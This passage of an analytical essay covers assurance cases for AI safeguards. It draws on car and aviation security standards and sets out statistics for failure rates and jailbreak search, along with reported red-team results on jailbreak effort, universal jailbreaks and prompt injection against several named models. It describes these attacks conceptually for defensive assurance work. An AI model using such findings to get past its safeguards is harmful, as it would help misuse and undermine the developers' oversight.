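Users also give up privacy. OpenAI's process includes a government ID check and know-your-customer screening, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires programme members to let it retain their data, with some exemptions. Outside the security programme, it may ask a small group of users with flagged accounts for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Users have criticised the data retention policies of Persona, the company that runs these checks for Anthropic.

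Individual members of OpenAI's programme need a paid plan and a physical security key. The key makes a stolen password less useful to an attacker. The programme isn't available in every region, and support staff can't overturn a refusal. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, and told their owners to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

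## Keeping the operating domain and adding a separate security case

Restricting what people can type makes a general-purpose assistant much less useful. Makers of cars and aircraft instead keep an operating domain for ordinary conditions and human error, and address deliberate attacks in a separate security process with its own evidence.

### How car makers divide the work

Three standards cover most causes of hazards in cars. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing is broken, for instance because the software misreads a camera image. ISO/SAE International's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), or ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks. An overview in ISO 21448 assigns each cause of a hazard to a standard, and four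 of its entries are relevant here.

| Cause of the hazard | Standard |
|---|---|
| Fault in an electrical or electronic system | ISO 26262 |
| Limitation of an AI-based algorithm | ISO 21448 |
| Foreseeable misuse by the driver or other road users | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attack that exploits a security vulnerability | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The same weakness can therefore fall under different standards. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. ISO 21448 covers the problem if the sign's ordinary appearance confuses the software, but if somebody alters the sign to make cars brake, it presumably becomes a security problem.

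The safety case still covers misuse. ISO (2022) defines misuse as use in a way the manufacturer did not intend, such as switching on a highway function in a city, where the car may miss a stop sign. A driver who falls asleep when they should be supervising the car is also misusing it. The definition excludes deliberate alterations to the system and any use intended to cause harm.

ISO 21448 also excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A draft quoted by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, gives the example of a driver who attaches a fake hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. It is unclear whether ISO/SAE 21434 covers this case. That standard defines an attack as deliberate action to carry out a threat scenario, which involves compromising a property of an asset, such as its integrity or availability.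 The fake hand arguably compromises the integrity of the sensor's reading, but the driver hasn't broken into anything and doesn't want to crash.

Jailbreakers are in much the same position. They are usually legitimate users of the service, and they use its ordinary interface to try to get past a safeguard. So the closest parallel to a jailbreak is a case that the car standards handle least clearly. A revision of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and its stated scope still excludes feature abuse and cybersecurity threats.

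The standards also define risk differently. ISO 21448 combines the probability of harm with its severity. A maker might use traffic statistics to set a limit of one accident per so many kilometres, then use a long endurance run without dangerous behaviour as evidence of meeting it. ISO/SAE 21434 combines the impact of an attack with its feasibility (how easily somebody could carry it out). Its definition of risk doesn't include how often anyone will try. The maker sets out this evidence in a "cybersecurity case", the security counterpart of a safety case.

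### How aviation treats attacks on learned components

Aviation security rules cover "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with systems on the ground or on board. EASA expects the maker of an aircraft system to assess the security risks, reduce them to an acceptable level, and use analysis, reviews and security-oriented robustness tests to verify that the protections work. Its guidance on this, AMC 20-42, also applies to airborne systems that contain machine learning.

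EASA's concept paper adds three objectives for learned components. The applicant has to identify security risks that affect safety, including those specific to machine learning, document how it will reduce them, and show that the measures are effective. The paper suggests considering three types of attack:

- In an evasion attack, small changes to the input cause large changes in the output.
- In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters data to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.
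- In an oracle attack, the attacker sends a series of carefully designed inputs and studies the answers, often to prepare something worse.

The oracle attack uses the same kind of feedback as the password guesser on Tenex. Many people develop jailbreaks in roughly the same way.

EASA warns that a learned component's protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology, because no known defence works in all cases. It therefore wants these systems to fail safely and securely when they meet a new kind of attack. This is a practical reason to keep the security case separate from the operating-domain argument, because a newly discovered attack can invalidate the security case even if operating conditions such as takeoffs and weather haven't changed.

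The word "unauthorised" marks a clear boundary in an aircraft, where passengers may not send commands to the flight controls, but almost none in a chat service, where users may type whatever they like. EASA has not yet had to decide where the boundary lies for language models. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the 2025 rule proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later.

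### What the division preserves

The main advantage of the split is that a jailbreak does not make the ordinary claim false. Suppose random tests support a developer's claim that an assistant fails on at most one in 10,000 ordinary requests. If someone then publishes a jailbreak, the developer has a serious security problem, but the claim is still true for ordinary users, such as a patient asking about a prescription.

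Evidence about ordinary use also accumulates. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that, with no other information, $n$ hours without failure give only even odds of another $n$. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, because they understand its design, the same record makes about $10n$ further hours without failure likely. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can have this confidence in learned components, since nobody understands their workings well enough. Even the inference that doesn't rely on prior confidence works only if future hours resemble past ones, and a year without failures may mean that nobody attacked the system.

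Security engineers can assess a weakness without guessing how often people will attack. *The Notion of Security Risk* turns its stages of exploitation into a five-level scale and combines this with the severity of the harm. Level 3 means that an exploit exists, and the two levels above it concern getting the exploit into the system. An attack that only uses the services a system offers, such as a jailbreak typed into a chat window, needs no installation, so level 3 is the highest level that applies to it.

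The scale does not require a probability, but it is too coarse to show whether a developer's safeguards have improved. A jailbreak that took ten minutes to find and one that took a year are both at level 3. A claim about a stated class of attackers with a stated budget distinguishes them, so it is a better basis for the security case.

### Adding hostile causes to a safety case

Some safety engineers think the division is no longer useful. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) draw the same contrast as Khlaaf between protecting a system and protecting its surroundings. But if an attacker can take over a system and use it to hurt people, protecting the system is part of protecting everybody else. They add that makers can no longer assume special-purpose equipment is immune to malware or separated from outside networks by an "air gap", because safety systems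 now use commodity hardware and standard communication protocols.

Netkachova and Bloomfield's *Security Informed Safety* gives the example of an attack in Ukraine in December 2015. Intruders disconnected substations, cutting off power to 80,000 customers, and also flooded the companies' phone systems and wiped computers. The operators could not have used records of equipment failure to estimate how likely this combination was, unless one accepts Driscoll's view that anything an attacker can do will eventually happen by chance.

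Bloomfield and colleagues show what changes using an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient at a set rate. The list of hazards stays the same, because an overdose is a hazard whether a worn part or an intruder causes it. But the estimate of how likely each hazard is to lead to an accident changes, because the engineers can no longer assume that the surroundings are benign. Bloomfield and colleagues then go through the case claim by claim.

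| Claim in the original case | What the engineers add |
|---|---|
| The device delivers its service safely | A description of the attackers and their resources, and claims that the device keeps information confidential and doesn't help attacks on itself or others |
| It will remain safe in future | Malicious events alongside component failures, and the prospect that better attackers will shorten its useful life |
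| Staff have configured it correctly | Independent checks and limited access to the configuration tools |
| Users have the right training | Security awareness |
| The delivered device matches the one that was evaluated | The same claim, with much closer scrutiny of the supply chain |
| Known vulnerabilities and hazards have been dealt with | The possibility that a development tool inserts malicious code or deliberately hides what it finds |

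The entry about development tools is the strongest reason for joining the two cases. Suppose the original argument is that the pump rarely gives an overdose because its flow sensor passed 5,000 tests. Accounting for an intruder who changes the dose settings adds a branch to the argument and leaves the sensor branch unchanged. An attacker who tampers with the test software undermines the sensor branch too, because the sensor may not have passed those tests. Poisoning a language model's training or test data undermines the evidence about the model in the same way. The estimated rate of ordinary failures therefore depends on at least one security claim, namely that nobody has interfered with the evidence behind it.

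Treating the cases separately can also hide conflicts between them. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that many railway and power systems stop when something seems wrong, which is good for safety but makes it easy for an attacker to shut down the service. Similarly, a chat service that suspends accounts after suspicious requests could suspend an innocent user who uploads a document in which someone else has hidden suspicious text.

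If attackers may reach an insecure pump, its maker can't show that it is safe there. Netkachova and Bloomfield make this point when they call a safety case without security "incomplete and unconvincing". The argument doesn't justify the stronger slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe", because an insecure pump that nobody attacks may never hurt anyone.

Netkachova and Bloomfield would hold claims about attacks to the same standard of evidence. In 2013, the researcher Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to argue that someone could hijack an airliner with an Android phone. They reply that the simulation was not realistic and that the hack would not work on a real aircraft's certified flight systems. A joint case would have shown this by requiring evidence that the simulator matched the aircraft.

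Joining the safety and security cases takes a lot of work. Bloomfield and colleagues find that a significant portion of the safety case has to address security explicitly, and that the design sometimes has to change substantially. They also expect it to be "problematical" to show that security risks are as low as is reasonably practicable, the usual test in British safety law. Still, a single case can join the arguments without merging their numbers. One branch can rest on random tests and another on attempts to break the system, as long as the case states where one relies on the other.

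### Ordinary users and attackers in one text box

Security engineers who work on cars can often recognise an attack by its route. For example, data sent to the brakes by radio is unlikely to come from the driver. This is harder with language models because they receive everything as text, and the same sentence may come from a nurse who wants to avoid giving a fatal dose of a medicine or from someone who wants to give one.

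The person at risk may also be a third party. If a model helps someone poison a relative, the victim may never have used the service. The attacker may not be a user either. If an assistant reads a user's email and obeys instructions that a stranger hid in a message, the stranger never opened the assistant, and the user did nothing unusual.

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) respond by dropping the distinction. They call any input an adversarial attack if it may lead to output that the developer did not intend. Because motives are often ambiguous, the "adversary" can be a criminal, a curious user, a bot or somebody who stumbled on a bad phrasing. Every unintended output that reaches a user counts as an incident, whatever the motive and whether or not it does harm.

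They sketch two assurance cases on this basis. For a model that translates computer code, the evidence includes tests that the translated program still does what the original did and checks for common security holes. For a model that handles ordinary language, the evidence includes filters that look for known jailbreak patterns or unusual strings of text. In both cases, the developer expects some attacks to succeed and revises the argument after learning of them.

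This is a sensible way to run incident response, since a dangerous answer needs fixing regardless of who asked for it. It is less suitable for a statistical claim, because a single failure rate for all such inputs depends on how many people are searching for failures and how well they do it. Treating attackers as part of the input distribution has the same problem. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues do not propose a single failure rate.

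Keeping two categories creates a different problem, because the developer has to decide which requests came from attackers. Suppose an assistant fails on 100 out of 100 million requests, or one in a million. If the developer attributes 90 of those failures to attackers, the ordinary failure rate falls to about one in ten million without any change to the model. This gives the developer an incentive to classify failures as attacks. Even an honest reviewer could classify too many that way, because a request looks more suspicious once it has produced something dangerous.

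The developer can avoid this by classifying inputs according to how testers obtain them, regardless of the user's motive. The ordinary claim then covers requests drawn at random from traffic, including those from people who ask for something forbidden once and give up, and every failure in the sample counts against it. The attack claim covers what people can achieve by searching for inputs that make the system fail, and its evidence comes from testers who run such searches.

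Counting users who belong to both groups twice only makes the total more pessimistic. Leaving someone out of both groups is more dangerous. For example, a red team that only types into the chat window will miss an outsider who hides instructions in an email, and a random sample of last month's traffic probably won't include such messages if they are rare.

If the developer samples all traffic, an influx of attackers can raise the measured failure rate even when ordinary users are no worse off. The developer could report a second figure that excludes accounts flagged as hostile, provided it flagged them before anyone looked at the model's answers.

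### Foreseeable misuse in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Unlike the definition of misuse in ISO 21448, the car standard, it has no exception for people who intend to cause harm. Developers of a chat assistant can easily foresee that some users will ask for help with a crime, so jailbreaking could well count as foreseeable misuse under the Act, although ISO 21448 would exclude it.

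Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Article 15(5) separately requires protection against adversarial attacks. It refers to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how a system behaves, which fits an intruder better than a paying customer who rewords a question. If jailbreaks by customers fall outside Article 15(5), the misuse provision may still cover them, so the gap is narrower than in the car standards.

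The Act's reporting duties depend on an incident's consequences. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues describe a serious incident as one that leads to outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or disruption of critical infrastructure. Showing that the user meant harm does not by itself exclude an incident from this definition.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act defines these models' "systemic risk" partly by reasonably foreseeable negative effects on matters such as public health and safety, a test that again doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. For models with systemic risk, it calls for safety measures that are robust against jailbreaks, and it covers theft of the models and unauthorised access to them in a separate security commitment.

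The code therefore still separates safety from security, but it treats jailbreaks as a safety problem. This seems to fit language models better than the car makers' version. Stealing a model's weights resembles breaking into a car's computer, but a jailbreak produces the output that the safety measures are supposed to prevent.

### The claim in two terms

A developer who keeps both cases can write the overall claim as a pair. The first term limits the failure rate on inputs from sampled traffic, whose distribution is $O$. The second is the threat-model claim, for every attacker in a class $A$ with budget $b$ and goal $g$:

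$$\Pr_{x \sim O}[\text{the system fails on } x] \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr[\text{the attacker achieves } g] \le \delta .$$

Both have to be true, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other. Adding $q$ to $\delta$ also makes no sense, because $q$ is a probability per request and $\delta$ is a probability per attacker, who may send thousands of requests.

Tests can provide a rate only for the ordinary-use term. If random tests support a $q$ of $10^{-6}$, ten million requests a day should produce at most about ten failures a day on average, as long as the traffic stays similar.

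The attack term is conditional on an attack, so the number of successes also depends on the number of attackers, which the tests don't measure. If tests support a $\delta$ of 5%, the expected number of successes a year is at most 0.5 with ten attackers and 50 with 1,000.

Some decisions do require a single figure, for example when a government sets a limit on expected deaths. If each attacker succeeds at most once, the expected harm per year from the users and attackers that the claim covers is at most

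$$nqh + N\delta D,$$

where $n$ is the number of ordinary requests per year, $h$ the average harm from an ordinary failure, $N$ the number of attackers, and $D$ the average damage from a successful attack. The developer can count $n$ and estimate $h$ from past incidents. But $N$ has to come from intelligence or expert opinion, as in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, and for rare disasters so does $D$.

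*The Notion of Security Risk* would leave $N$ out of an engineering assessment, which seems too strict when someone has to decide whether to release a model. A reasonable compromise is to publish $q$ and $\delta$ as test results and show the total for several values of $N$, so that readers who disagree about the number of attackers can still use the rest of the calculation.

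## Whether tests against attackers predict later attackers

A published $\delta$ records what one group of testers achieved with the tools they had at the time, but it is meant to cover later attackers. Forecasts from past attacks, like those of Jones and colleagues, also assume that future attackers will resemble earlier ones. The case for most of the alternatives to a plain input distribution depends on whether results carry over in this way, which is a factual question. Software testers have studied it for longer than AI developers have, because they often search hard for a bug, find none, and have to decide what that means.

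### What a failed search shows

Suppose testers send 1,000 randomly drawn requests to an assistant and sort the answers into kinds. None of the answers is harmful. Most kinds turn up many times, but 12 turn up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer will be of a kind nobody has seen yet is

$$\frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{12}{1000} = 1.2\%,$$

where $N$ is the number of tests and $n_1$ the number of kinds seen exactly once. The method is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1953 paper Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, cites for the formula. To see why it works, pick one of the 1,000 answers at random and pretend that it came last. The chance that it is the only one of its kind, and so would have been a surprise after the other 999, is 12 in 1,000. The next answer is about as likely to be a surprise.

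A harmful answer would be a new kind, so its estimated chance is at most 1.2%. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies the same reasoning when fuzzing, which searches for bugs by running a program on many machine-generated inputs, has found no vulnerabilities. For the assistant, the zero-failure bound is tighter, at 0.3% with 95% confidence, but it depends only on the number of tests, while the Good–Turing estimate also depends on how many kinds of answer appeared exactly once. If 300 kinds had each appeared once, the estimate would be 30%, and the testers would know that they had seen little of what the assistant can do.

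*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that security assessors estimate the chance that an attacker will find a vulnerability the assessors missed. The estimate holds only if the attacker has similar or fewer resources than the assessors and a tool no more efficient than theirs. The paper recommends that security certificates state such conditions clearly.

That condition can easily fail. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how a human auditor found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a widely used program for playing audio and video, in December 2024, after it had been continuously fuzzed for a long time. The fuzzers may have had little chance of finding anything more, but the auditor was searching in a different way.

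When the search method stays the same, the estimate can be very accurate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested it on eight programs, using a fuzzer that draws its inputs without learning from earlier results. They ran the fuzzer 20 times on each program and compared each estimate with the result of running as many inputs again. Counting the pieces of code that had run exactly once usually gave estimates that were too high, because a single input can reach hundreds of new pieces. Lee and Böhme instead counted the inputs that had reached such code, which reduced the median error to a fifth. In one day-long run on Freetype2, a library for displaying fonts, 59 inputs had reached the 425 pieces of code that had run only once. When as many inputs were run again as in the whole first run, 58 of them reached new code.

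### When the search learns from its own results

Widely used "greybox" fuzzers learn from earlier inputs. They save any input that reaches new code and create later inputs by changing the saved ones. Suppose a bug lies behind two obstacles, and a random change gets past each of them once in 10,000 tries. A fuzzer that doesn't learn will hit the bug about once in 100 million inputs. A greybox fuzzer saves the first input that gets past the first obstacle, and each later change to that input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the bug. An estimate based only on the tests run before that input was saved would therefore be far too low for the tests that follow.

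Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimators designed for non-learning fuzzers substantially understate the risk when used with fuzzers that learn. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level, the true risk might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level. Böhme (2018) was more hopeful in *STADS*, because the bias shrank over a 48-hour campaign and should vanish in the limit as discoveries slow down. The findings are compatible because engineers have to stop long before that limit.

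The 2021 paper proposed two kinds of correction. The Reset estimator counts only discoveries made since the fuzzer last added to its saved inputs. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer uses each input. Lee and Böhme compared both with their own variant of Mean Local on the same eight programs, again with 20 campaigns for each.

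| Estimator | Typical error in the chance of a new discovery |
|---|---|
| Reset | about 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | about 70 times too high |
| Lee and Böhme's variant | about 33 times too high |

The Reset estimator's estimates were at least 100 times too low for every program, and about 200,000 times too low for one that captures network traffic. Lee and Böhme warn that such errors could lead a security researcher to think a vulnerability is much less likely than it is. An estimate that is 33 times too high is safer, though it may lead testers to continue long after they could have stopped.

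People who develop jailbreaks work much like a greybox fuzzer, since they keep a wording that partly works and try to improve it. But it is harder to estimate what they will find than what a fuzzer will find. Lee and Böhme had a complete record of every saved input, and the same tool went on searching the same program. A developer who wants to know what strangers will find has only the logs of its own testers. It can reasonably take a steady supply of new kinds of jailbreak as a sign that the search is unfinished, but if the testers stop finding new kinds, they may only have run out of ideas.

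### Measured effort against deployed safeguards

Evaluators of AI safeguards have mostly measured how long experts need to get past them. The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer biological misuse requests reliably. Doing the same with the later system took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

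The ratio of about 40 comes from only two searches, so it is very uncertain. Suppose search times follow an exponential distribution, as in the earlier example of attackers who need 100 hours on average. If both systems were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first with probability $1/(1+40)$, or about 2.4%. The later safeguards were therefore probably stronger, but it is hard to say by how much, because at 95% confidence one search of seven hours is consistent with an average anywhere from about 2 to about 275 hours.

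The figures also vary between topics and companies. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's tests, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The institute attributes such differences mostly to how much companies invest in their defences. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break in a public attack competition, where capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

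Results from 2026 are mixed. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak past the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* cites OpenAI's system card as reporting that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks.

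The research nonprofit FAR.AI got a different result in a much larger test in July 2026, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models, then 500 assembled by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

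| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The zeros are good evidence about this kind of attack. If the team drew the 1,000 combinations at random from the whole pool, the zeros show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of combinations are universal jailbreaks. But the pool has 100 million combinations, so up to 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) says that a model with no universal jailbreak in the test "is not certified secure", and that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools.

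Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's answers, which probably explains part of the difference from the institute's results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the institute had broken its safeguards in six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the institute's attack, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version.

### From one set of attackers to another

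In FAR.AI's tests, 6.3% of random combinations worked against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the experts' combinations, a factor of 12. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%, a factor of 26. A developer who used the random attempts to forecast the experts' success rate would have underestimated it by those factors, even though the experts used the same building blocks and did not tailor their combinations to any model.

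Random attempts predicted the order of the experts' results much better, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas. Tests with unskilled attackers may therefore be useful for deciding which safeguards to work on first, but unreliable for estimating $\delta$ for more skilled attackers.

OpenAI tries to measure such transfer with "held-out" attackers, which it keeps out of training. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a fixed set of difficult prompts, half of them written by an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. In a second test, held-out attackers respond to the tested model's answers over several turns. The model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Plotting the pass rate against $n$ gives the kind of curve that a threat-model claim needs,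 at least for automated attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than earlier models.

The card also reports results for two sources of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material an AI agent will read. Against OpenAI's own automated attacker, a kind it also uses in training, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. On 1,810 attacks from arenas run by Gray Swan, an outside testing company, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a factor of about three. The tests measure different things, so the factors aren't strictly comparable. But we would expect a smaller gain against outsiders if training on an attacker helps most against similar attackers.

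Comparisons between models can also be biased toward the newer one. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. At least some of the test prompts come from attacker models that OpenAI had told to beat past GPT models. The older models were bound to do badly on those prompts, and nobody had yet had the same chance to design prompts against Astra.

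Much weaker evidence was once common in published research. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success near zero. Attacks adapted to the defences got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most.

### How long a measured budget lasts

Supporters of budget-based claims can point out that attackers have needed more effort where developers invested in safeguards. For biological misuse, the time needed rose from minutes to hours in six months, following new layers of safeguards that the institute can name. It is also easier for a test to support these claims than to support a forecast. If a skilled, well-paid red team needs 70 hours, a novice who starts with the same information will very probably need at least as long. Results carry over fairly safely from stronger attackers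 to weaker ones, and the safety case of Clymer and colleagues relies on this.

The argument fails when the novice no longer starts with the same information. Someone who gets a working jailbreak from a friend does not need to spend any time finding one, as in the earlier example of 1,000 attackers who share what they find. Better tools have a similar effect. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A novice who runs such a tool may do better than an unaided expert could a year earlier. Any budget in hours is therefore specific to the tools and public knowledge available on a particular date.

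Defenders improve too, so a budget won't necessarily keep falling. Davies describes attackers and defenders as evolving together. A developer who patches quickly may have stronger safeguards six months after a test than on the day. We can't tell from a test result which side will improve faster, though the institute's record so far suggests that skilled attackers eventually get past the safeguards.

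### Rescorla's objection and the adaptation buffer

Rescorla is more pessimistic in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (working draft, 26 July 2026), writing that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". On hosted services, Rescorla considers safeguards modestly effective and expects the arms race to continue. Developers may eventually make jailbreaking hard, but the pace of research suggests this won't happen soon, if ever.

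Open-weight models make the argument stronger. Anyone can download one and run it without the developer's filters. Training that makes such a model refuse requests is relatively easy to undo with little loss of ability, and uncensored versions of popular models are widely available. A developer also can't withdraw a model once people have copies, so its safeguards only have to fail once, perhaps to a technique unknown when the developer tested it. Rescorla argues that, at best, safeguards on hosted models force well-funded attackers to use open ones, which means supplying their own computers and accepting slightly worse results. He concludes that policy makers have to focus on the downstream effects of misuse.

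A threat-model claim about a hosted assistant can be true even if Rescorla's argument is right, because the assistant could resist every attacker in the stated class while some of them get the same help from an open model. Timm and colleagues raise a similar concern about hosted models, since a terrorist refused by one model can try another. The value of $\delta$ for one product is therefore a poor guide to how much harm AI will help people do. In Clymer and colleagues' calculation, a capable open model raises the chance that a novice succeeds without the developer's assistant, so the harm attributed to the assistant can fall while total harm rises.

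The UK AI Security Institute gives the best reply, and it accepts most of this argument. It agrees that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, partly because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper. But it argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can still delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and easy to get. Defenders can use this "adaptation buffer" to deploy beneficial applications, strengthen rules and make society more resilient. The institute puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so the buffer may be about that long if safeguards on the closed models hold.

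A six-month delay could be very useful in computer security, where defenders can use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers have one as good. The delay is probably less useful in biology, since developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes much longer. The reply supports using safeguards to delay attackers, but it does not rebut most of Rescorla's case against relying on them permanently.

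### Expiry dates and retesting

If safeguards mainly buy time, a claim about them should say how much. A developer could add an end date to the threat-model claim:

$$\text{for every attacker in } A \text{ with budget } b \text{ who starts before date } T,\quad \Pr[\text{the attacker achieves } g] \le \delta .$$

The developer can choose $T$ from the margin in the test. Suppose a red team needed $E_0$ hours to break the safeguards, the claim requires at least $b$, and better tools halve the time needed every $d$ months. The margin then runs out after

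$$d \log_2\frac{E_0}{b}$$

months. If $E_0$ is 70 hours and $b$ is 20, this comes to about 14 months for $d = 8$ and about five months for $d = 3$. Nobody knows the right value of $d$ for jailbreaks. The institute estimated in 2025 that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI can complete was doubling at least every eight months, which is a rough indication of how fast attackers' tools improve. A cautious developer would assume something faster.

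The formula assumes gradual change. A new automated attack can suddenly use up the whole margin, so the claim also needs a list of events that end it early. The list should include a universal jailbreak becoming public and any change to the model or its safeguards, even an upgrade. For example, the expert-guided test found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas it found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

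After GPT-5.5's safeguards failed the institute's test, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Under a retesting rule, OpenAI would have had no current claim until someone could check the version people were using.

A retest has to include new attacks. Repeating old attacks checks whether the patches still work, but a developer who did only that could report steady improvement while new attacks became easier. For Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. FAR.AI plans to test new models as companies release them and to revise its methods periodically as attacks and defences change.

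Retesting would also build a record of how often such claims hold. Each claim predicts that attackers with budget $b$ will rarely succeed before date $T$, and later tests and incidents can contradict it. If 20 similar claims all held until their end dates, the zero-failure bound would put their failure rate below 14% at 95% confidence. This again assumes that future claims resemble past ones, and a sudden advance in attack tools could defeat many of them at once. But this assumption is weaker than assuming that next year's prompts will resemble this year's. It can hold even if attackers change all their prompts, as long as developers keep setting end dates with similar caution.
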